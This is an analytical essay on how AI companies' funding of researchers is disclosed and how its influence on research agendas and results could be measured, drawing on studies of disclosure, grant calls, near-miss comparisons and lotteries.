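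Ties through donors, such as a foundation with shares in an AI company, are especially easy to miss because few disclosure forms cover donors' investments. But these indirect ties are weaker than a salary from the company, and a rule requiring disclosure of every donor's investments would make declarations too long to read.

### One expert in several roles

Another gap involves Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's two chairs, who also advises the Alignment Project, which gave a grant to his non-profit, LawZero. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about the arrangement. According to Kahl, the government answered that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects get money.

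That answer removes the most obvious worry, but advisers who guide a fund's research focus can influence who gets funded before anyone applies, because a fund that favours a certain kind of research tends to favour the people who do it. The government announced the board on the day it published the first call, so the advisers could have influenced that call only if they had been consulted earlier. The member also asked which interests the advisers had declared and whether any had stepped aside, but the answer didn't cover either question.

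Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, and neither LawZero's grant nor Bengio's connection to it was secret. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision, but none has to show that it considered how one person's roles affect each other. He proposes only that each institution consider a person's other roles when they are relevant to the job in question, and he does not want a global supervisor of experts.

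### How people respond to disclosure

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more than when they didn't have to. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning.

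The result changes if people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This finding is encouraging for small favours such as paid travel, which most academics can do without, but less relevant to a laboratory that can't run its experiments without a company's model.

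Readers react to funding disclosures, but sometimes too crudely. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had funded it, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. If the same happens in AI safety, authors who disclose industry ties will lose credibility even when their work is careful, while those who hide such ties will not. Disclosure therefore needs some enforcement, so that authors who comply aren't put at a disadvantage.

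Peer reviewers may barely react to conflict-of-interest statements. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed authors' statements to some reviewers but not others, and the two groups rated the papers' quality about the same. Those who saw the statements may have judged the papers purely on their merits, or they may not have known how to use the information. Either way, NeurIPS would probably gain little by showing its reviewers the same statements without advice on what to look for.

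None of these experiments involved AI research, and in the first two, advisers either met their clients' needs or failed to within a single session. A scientist's reputation lasts for decades, which should make deliberate exaggeration less tempting.

### Prompts, audits and penalties

The easiest remedy is to ask authors more often and more precisely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose prompting authors several times during submission and explaining clearly when a tie counts. The wording probably matters more than the number of prompts. An author who considers a Google grant irrelevant can sincerely answer no to "Do you have any competing interests?" but would find it harder to answer no to "Has any technology company given you money, credits or data in the past five years?"

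They also suggest that authors without ties replace the usual statement with a specific one, for example that they have never received funding from, worked with or been employed by any social media company. A specific statement would help readers find independent research and is much harder to sign by mistake.

Audits of past papers could correct the record, but audits that rely on public records will mostly find joint publications and announced awards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that only 14% of the years of company funding had appeared in public records. Unrestricted gifts, consulting work and shares are among the ties most likely to be missed. An audit would therefore fall most heavily on people whose ties had left a public trace.

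Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose mandatory retraction, which goes too far. Retracting every paper in their data that wrongly declared no competing interests would remove nearly a third of the set, including many with sound results. A correction gives readers the missing information and keeps the results in the literature. Retraction makes more sense where an author lied about a tie that could have affected the result. For reviewers and editors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest removal from the reviewer pool or an ethics investigation, neither of which would take research away from readers.

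### Public registers

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a database of authors' ties, shared across journals, mainly to prevent honest mistakes. It would also spare authors from filling in a new form for each journal. But if it relied on authors to report their own ties, it would miss any they left out.

A register that companies had to fill in would be more complete. US law already requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors for a public database. A similar rule for AI companies could cover gifts, credits, fellowships and data access, and it would also include people who write preprints and blog posts. Companies have the records for this. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who won its open grants and fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. A count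 of people isn't directly comparable to a count of publications, and some winners may not have published yet, but the company's list clearly contains ties that are hard to find in papers.

Such a register would mean more paperwork for small companies, and it could list a student with $200 of free credits alongside a professor with a million-dollar gift. A minimum value for reporting would solve most of these problems. The register would also need to include donations from company founders and their foundations, or funding could shift to those sources.

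### Protecting the choice of projects and the results

Readers can learn from a disclosure who paid for a study, but not which studies went unfunded, so disclosure does little about funders' influence on what gets studied. Pooled funds with outside selection address that problem more directly, because no single company picks the recipients. Tucker and colleagues likewise recommend pooled or ring-fenced money for the UN panel, so that no government's contribution can be tied to a particular output. AI companies have already contributed to one such fund, the Alignment Project, but its rules allow funders to score applications. A better version would bar this and require grantees to name every contributor in their papers.

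Outside selection can't remove all company influence over the agenda, because companies will give to funds whose topics they like and can leave when the topics change. Thomas Dietterich, in his comment under the Princeton CITP post, advises researchers to prepare for company money to disappear. He also suggests setting up an advisory committee to periodically criticise their research agenda and evaluate the results. Such a committee would help individual laboratories, provided the company doesn't choose its members.

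A guaranteed right to publish protects results from being suppressed, but it doesn't protect the choice of topics. It matters most for evaluators inside AI companies, whose contracts differ on whether they have this right. For academics, the guarantee should apply from the first analysis onward. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company with its own data can look at the results before deciding whether to invite outside researchers. Even a registered report, in which a journal agrees to publish before seeing the results, doesn't prevent this if the company already knows what the data show.

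Ethics review could help reveal studies that are never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that journals routinely waive it for companies' experiments on their own users, although academics need approval for similar work. If journals required approval and advance registration from everyone, outsiders could count how many registered studies went unpublished. Companies could still avoid the requirement by keeping a study internal or posting it on their own websites, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want governments to make companies disclose at least which experiments they run.

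## What each way of measuring influence can show

The cases so far use six methods. Each can support a narrow conclusion, but none can show whether a company changed what researchers study or just funded people who already studied it.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV tracing | Grants, fellowships and jobs over a whole career | Ties that people leave off their CVs; whether a tie affected any paper | Disclosure |
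| Acknowledgement counts | Funders that authors name in a paper | Gifts, credits and jobs that authors don't mention | Disclosure |
| Topic comparison | Subjects on which companies, or authors with company ties, publish more or less than others | Unpublished work; the reason for the difference | Agendas |
| Effect-size comparison | Gaps between funded and independent studies of similar products | Shelved trials; questions nobody asked | Results |
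| Reading calls and contracts | What a funder asks for, and what it can edit or block | What applicants would have proposed otherwise; unwritten pressure | All three, but only as opportunities for influence |
| Interviews | Researchers' reasons for choosing a topic | How common those reasons are; influences that people don't notice or admit | Agendas |

The cases show that company ties are common among prominent researchers and that papers understate them. How common they look depends heavily on the method. The 84% from CVs and the 10% that Gnewuch and colleagues found in acknowledgements could both be right for the same group of people, because CVs cover whole careers and acknowledgements cover single papers.

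Companies and researchers with company ties also seem to give less attention to how the products work when people use them, though the topic comparisons are only weakly consistent on this.

The fields differ most in their evidence on whether funding affects results. Education researchers have measured a developer effect, in which developers' studies of their own products report larger benefits than independent studies do, and medicine has a similar gap. These gaps can be measured because companies and independent teams often test comparable products. AI safety has no such comparison yet. Embedded evaluators could provide one if a team paid by the company and one that isn't tested the same model without seeing each other's findings.

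### Why none of them separates selection from redirection

Counting topics can't show whether a company changed what researchers study or picked people who already studied those topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 company-funded researchers study interpretability, compared with 40 of 100 others. The company may have picked 60 people who already studied it, or picked 40 and persuaded another 20 to switch. Similarly, Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell from their data whether scientists gain company ties because they are famous or become famous because of those ties.

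Effect-size comparisons have the same weakness. If a developer's study finds a larger benefit because it used a narrow test, the comparison can't show whether the developer hired a researcher who always uses narrow tests or persuaded a researcher to use one.

Following funded researchers over time can show whether they changed topic, but not whether the funding caused the change, because many people changed topic after ChatGPT came out, with or without a grant. Interviews can identify someone who switched for the money, but a researcher may misremember what they would have done without it. To separate the effect of funding from the effect of ChatGPT's release, researchers need to know what people studied before the money arrived, and they need a comparison group that shows what would have happened without it.

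### Narrow winners and narrow losers

A near-miss comparison relies on applicants just above and just below a funder's cut-off being much alike, since one more generous reviewer could have changed the outcome. The estimate is:

effect of the grant = change in topic among narrow winners − change in topic among narrow losers

Researchers can measure topic by how closely a person's abstracts resemble the funder's call. Software turns each text into a list of words with weights, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and then compares the lists. A standard score is the cosine similarity:

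similarity = Σ(aᵢ × cᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σcᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the weight of word *i* in the abstract and cᵢ is its weight in the call. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions. If an abstract has weights of 4 for "interpretability" and 3 for "classroom", and the call has weights of 4 for "interpretability" and 3 for "oversight", their similarity is (4 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64.

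The abstracts used for a similarity score should come from published papers, because every applicant writes a proposal to fit the call. Even then, a change in wording can show up in the score as a change of topic. Some of the academics whom Berman and colleagues interviewed had described their projects differently to attract money.

Suppose a fund makes 60 awards and narrowly rejects 40 applicants, roughly the Alignment Project's numbers. All the scores below are invented.

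| Group | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 winners | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| 40 narrow losers | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 |

The grant's estimated effect is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 × √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.041, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.14. The data would then be consistent with no effect, but also with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate.

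Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that all 60 winners narrowly won. If only 30 winners and 20 losers were close to the cutoff, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.17. A study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06, so a fund of this size would have to combine several rounds.

The same records can also be used to estimate selection. Suppose the average applicant scored 0.22 before applying and the winners finished at 0.42, which is 0.20 higher. Of that difference, 0.08 is selection, because the winners already scored 0.30 when they applied. Another 0.06 is the effect of the grant, and the remaining 0.06 is a rise that the losers also had.

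The losing applicants' movement could reflect a trend across the whole field, or the call for proposals could have caused it. Applicants spend weeks reading about the topic and finding collaborators, and some pursue the idea even if they lose. If the losers moved by 0.06 and similar researchers who never applied moved by only 0.02, the call may have caused the other 0.04. A near-miss comparison subtracts all of the losers' movement from the winners', so it can understate how far a funder has shifted a field.

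### Sudden changes in funding

Researchers can also look for an event that changed some people's funding for reasons unrelated to their work. They then compare how those people's research changed with how research changed among people the event didn't affect. This works if the two groups' research would have changed in the same way without the event. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the groups' research was changing in the same way beforehand.

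Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), applied this design to US government funding. They used records of every research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 to find narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40%. In fields that get any private money, the affected researchers' private funding rose by 29%. Their publications fell by about 15%, with the loss concentrated in basic and highly cited work, while their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled.

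Among patents owned by private firms, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research behind them, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

These researchers' total funding fell by about 14% while more of it came from companies, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. Babina and colleagues argue that a shortage of money alone should have reduced patents as well as papers, but patents rose. They measured the kind of output researchers produced, not their choice of topics, so the closest evidence of an effect on research agendas is the shift away from basic research.

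AI has had similar events. In 2004 the US government cut the defence research agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. The 2025 cuts at the Institute of Education Sciences are a more recent candidate, but they would be harder to study because they hit most education research at once and left few unaffected researchers for comparison. A better event to study would be a company suddenly closing a grant programme in one subject while keeping the others.

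### Lotteries among acceptable applicants

The cleanest design is a lottery. Reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners at random from that group. Winners and losers then differ only by chance, and the comparison covers everyone in the draw, not just the people near a cut-off.

Few funders have run experiments on science funding. A Brookings paper (2023) attributes this partly to cost and scale, which put such experiments out of reach for most individual academics, and partly to a lack of initiative. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, considered a field experiment on the size and length of grants but judged it far too expensive, because the median grant at the universities they studied was $300,000 over three years.

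Cost is a weaker objection to a lottery when a company already plans to give out the money, because the lottery would add little work beyond tracking applicants, which funders could do themselves. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed that federal agencies make research on their own methods part of their normal operations.

A more serious objection is that a lottery throws away the reviewers' judgement about which good application is best. A funder could limit this loss by funding the strongest applications, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots for the rest, but the result would then apply only to the middle group.

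Even a perfect lottery can't measure how the call for proposals influences what researchers study, because everyone in the draw has already responded to it. To measure that, a company could send different lists of topics to randomly chosen universities and compare what researchers there later study, including those who never apply.

### How undetected funding blurs a comparison

All these designs depend on identifying who received money. When a search misses a funding tie, the study counts a funded researcher as unfunded, which makes the two groups look more alike.

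Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers have company funding, and 60% of them study interpretability, compared with 40% of the other 700. The true gap is 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a search finds only 14% of the funded researchers, matching the share of company-funded years found in the check of journal editors' CVs. The search identifies 42 researchers as funded and wrongly counts the other 258 as unfunded. The group counted as unfunded then has 958 people, of whom 45% study interpretability, so the measured gap shrinks to about 15 points.

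In general, if *p* is the true share of researchers with company money and *d* is the share of them that the search finds:

share of the "unfunded" group with company money = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

measured gap = true gap × (1 − that share)

The blurring gets worse as company money becomes more common. With a detection rate of 14% and a true gap of 20 points, the results are:

| Researchers with company money | Share of the "unfunded" group with company money | Measured gap |
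|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18 points |
| 30% | 27% | 15 points |
| 50% | 46% | 11 points |
| 80% | 77% | 5 points |

In a field where nearly everyone has company funding, a study could therefore find almost no difference between funded and unfunded researchers even if the funding had a large effect. This is hard to correct for because the detection rate is uncertain. The estimate is 14%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 25%, so finding 42 funded people would be consistent with a true total anywhere from 168 to 840.

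The formula also holds only if the search is equally likely to find every tie. If it isn't, a comparison based on public records can overstate the gap as well as understate it. Suppose the company announces more of its grants for interpretability than for other work, so the search finds 36 of the 180 funded people who study it but only 6 of the other 120. The search still finds 14% of the funded people overall, but 86% of the known grantees study interpretability, and the measured gap is 41 points, about twice the true one.

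A near-miss comparison based on a company's own files avoids part of this problem because the company knows who won its grants, though it may not know who received money from its competitors. If a quarter of the narrow losers got a similar grant elsewhere with the same effect, the estimated effect in the earlier example would fall from 0.06 to 0.045.

### Whether money moves scientists between topics

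The best-known estimate of how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let scientists propose their own topics for most grants, but also issue targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to make the estimate.

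He first studied scientists' decisions to apply. About 140,000 scientists could have entered these competitions, which gave him more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. For each pair, he measured how closely the scientist's earlier papers matched the call. If scientists enter competitions far from their own work only when a lot of money is on offer, their choices show how much money it takes to get them to change topics.

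On average, a given scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of entering a given competition. That chance depended far more on how close the competition's topic was to the scientist's own work than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

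Myers estimates that scientists would want about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that moderate change is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), an earlier account of the research, put the price of a 30% change in direction at about $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants provided.

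He also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of budget limits unrelated to their work. Winners' later papers were closer to the call than losers' papers, so the grants redirected people, but the difference faded after four to five years. A one-off grant may therefore redirect someone only for a while, whereas a funder that renews its grants could have a longer effect.

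AI researchers probably need less money to switch topics than medical researchers do. A piece of equipment in a medical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, while someone who studies language models can take up a new question on the same computers. Students also have little past work to leave behind. NIH staff use targeted calls to fill gaps that scientists have neglected, perhaps because they find the topics unappealing, so a company with a fashionable topic might not need to pay as much. But if the price in AI is at least a tenth of Myers's figure, OpenAI's mental health grants, at up to $100,000 each, would mostly select people who already worked on something similar.

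Evidence from Sweden suggests that a call for grant applications can change applicants' research whether or not they win funding. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which drew 1,234 applications and had 152 winners. They scored how similar each scientist's papers were to the call, from five years before it to five years after, and matched applicants with similar scientists who hadn't applied.

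After the call, applicants moved towards its topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants. Unsuccessful applicants also moved more than non-applicants, by almost the same amount. Winners did not move significantly more than unsuccessful applicants, although only winners had the money and an obligation to do the work.

The simplest explanation is that writing the application caused most of the shift towards the topic. But applicants may already have been turning towards it and applied for that reason. Matching on five years of earlier papers makes this less likely, but it can't account for unpublished plans. Mancuso and Broström matched losers to winners on their careers and past topics, not on their scores, so the losers may not have come close to winning. With 152 winners, they could also have missed a small effect of winning.

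Research on clean energy suggests that grants have a larger effect. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found that funded US scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched scientists did. The shift was largest for a government programme that recruits newcomers to energy research, and smaller for general calls for proposals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Swedish result. If most of the matched scientists never applied, the difference between the groups would combine the effects of applying for a grant and winning one.

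The length and size of a grant seem to matter less than its topic. Myers and Tham asked a national sample of US professors how they would respond to an imaginary grant of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, which supports the worry that short fellowships favour quick methods. But changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design mainly affects who seeks it. Their respondents could spend the money on any project, though, and people may not act as they say they would.

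All of that evidence concerns governments and foundations. The closest study of companies, *How Does Industry Shape Academic Science* (Xia, 2024), doesn't rely on grants. It is in effect a near-miss comparison of places instead of people. A large company choosing a site for a major new plant usually narrows the choice to a few US counties, and a trade magazine reports which county won and which came close. Xia used publications from 1990 to 2020 to compare university scientists in the winning counties with those in the counties that came close.

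After a company chose a county, scientists there produced 19.7% more papers relevant to its business than scientists in the losing counties. They did not publish less overall, and their work was not cited less. The shift occurred only with companies that funded research or employed highly skilled workers.

The shift remained when Xia excluded every scientist who had received the company's money or worked with it. It began right after the plant was announced, on average two years before it opened, and expanding an existing plant had no such effect. Xia concludes that many scientists changed direction because they hoped for money or joint projects later. A large plant also brings jobs for graduates and attention from local politicians, so hope of funding may not be the only cause.

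If the same happens in AI, the methods in the first table would miss much of it. A researcher who changes topic in the hope of a company grant but never gets one has no grant to list on a CV or in a conflict-of-interest statement, so every comparison would count that person as independent.

### Records and privacy

For outsiders to run these comparisons, a company would have to release the applications and reviewers' scores that a near-miss comparison needs, along with:

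- the text and date of each call, to measure how closely people's work matches it
- any awards that staff made against the scores
- the size and dates of each award
- the company's other support for the same people, such as gifts, computing credits and consulting fees
- for a lottery, the list of acceptable applicants and the result of the draw

This is a lot to ask, but it has a precedent. The Swedish foundation gave Mancuso and Broström its calls for proposals and every application, successful or not, with applicants' names, birth dates and publication lists.

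Applicants have good reasons to object to a public release. A rejected proposal may contain an idea that a competitor could use, and few people want colleagues to know how often they were turned down. Reviewers may write less candidly if they expect strangers to read their comments. A company could also object that the applications reveal its research plans.

Even with names removed from the data, anyone can identify a researcher by searching for a sentence from an abstract. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore withheld their data and the core of their code, because running the code would recreate the data. This protects individuals, but it means other researchers can't check who was counted as having a tie to industry.

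A company could instead calculate the similarity scores itself and publish only the numbers. That would protect the applicants' ideas, but outsiders would have to trust a calculation by a company with an interest in the result. It would be better for an independent body to hold the records and let approved researchers analyse them without taking copies away. Babina and colleagues worked under a similar arrangement when they linked university grants to confidential tax and career records. The US Census Bureau checked their results before publication for anything that could identify a person.

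Small programmes would still be a problem. If only about 40 applicants narrowly missed funding, a table that split them by country and subject could leave one person in a cell, so researchers might have to publish only overall averages or combine several funders' records. Companies can get consent more easily by asking for it on the application form, before anyone knows who has won. They would have to tell applicants that refusing won't affect the decision, and keep the answers from the reviewers. If many applicants refused, the remaining group might no longer be representative, so companies should also report how many refused.
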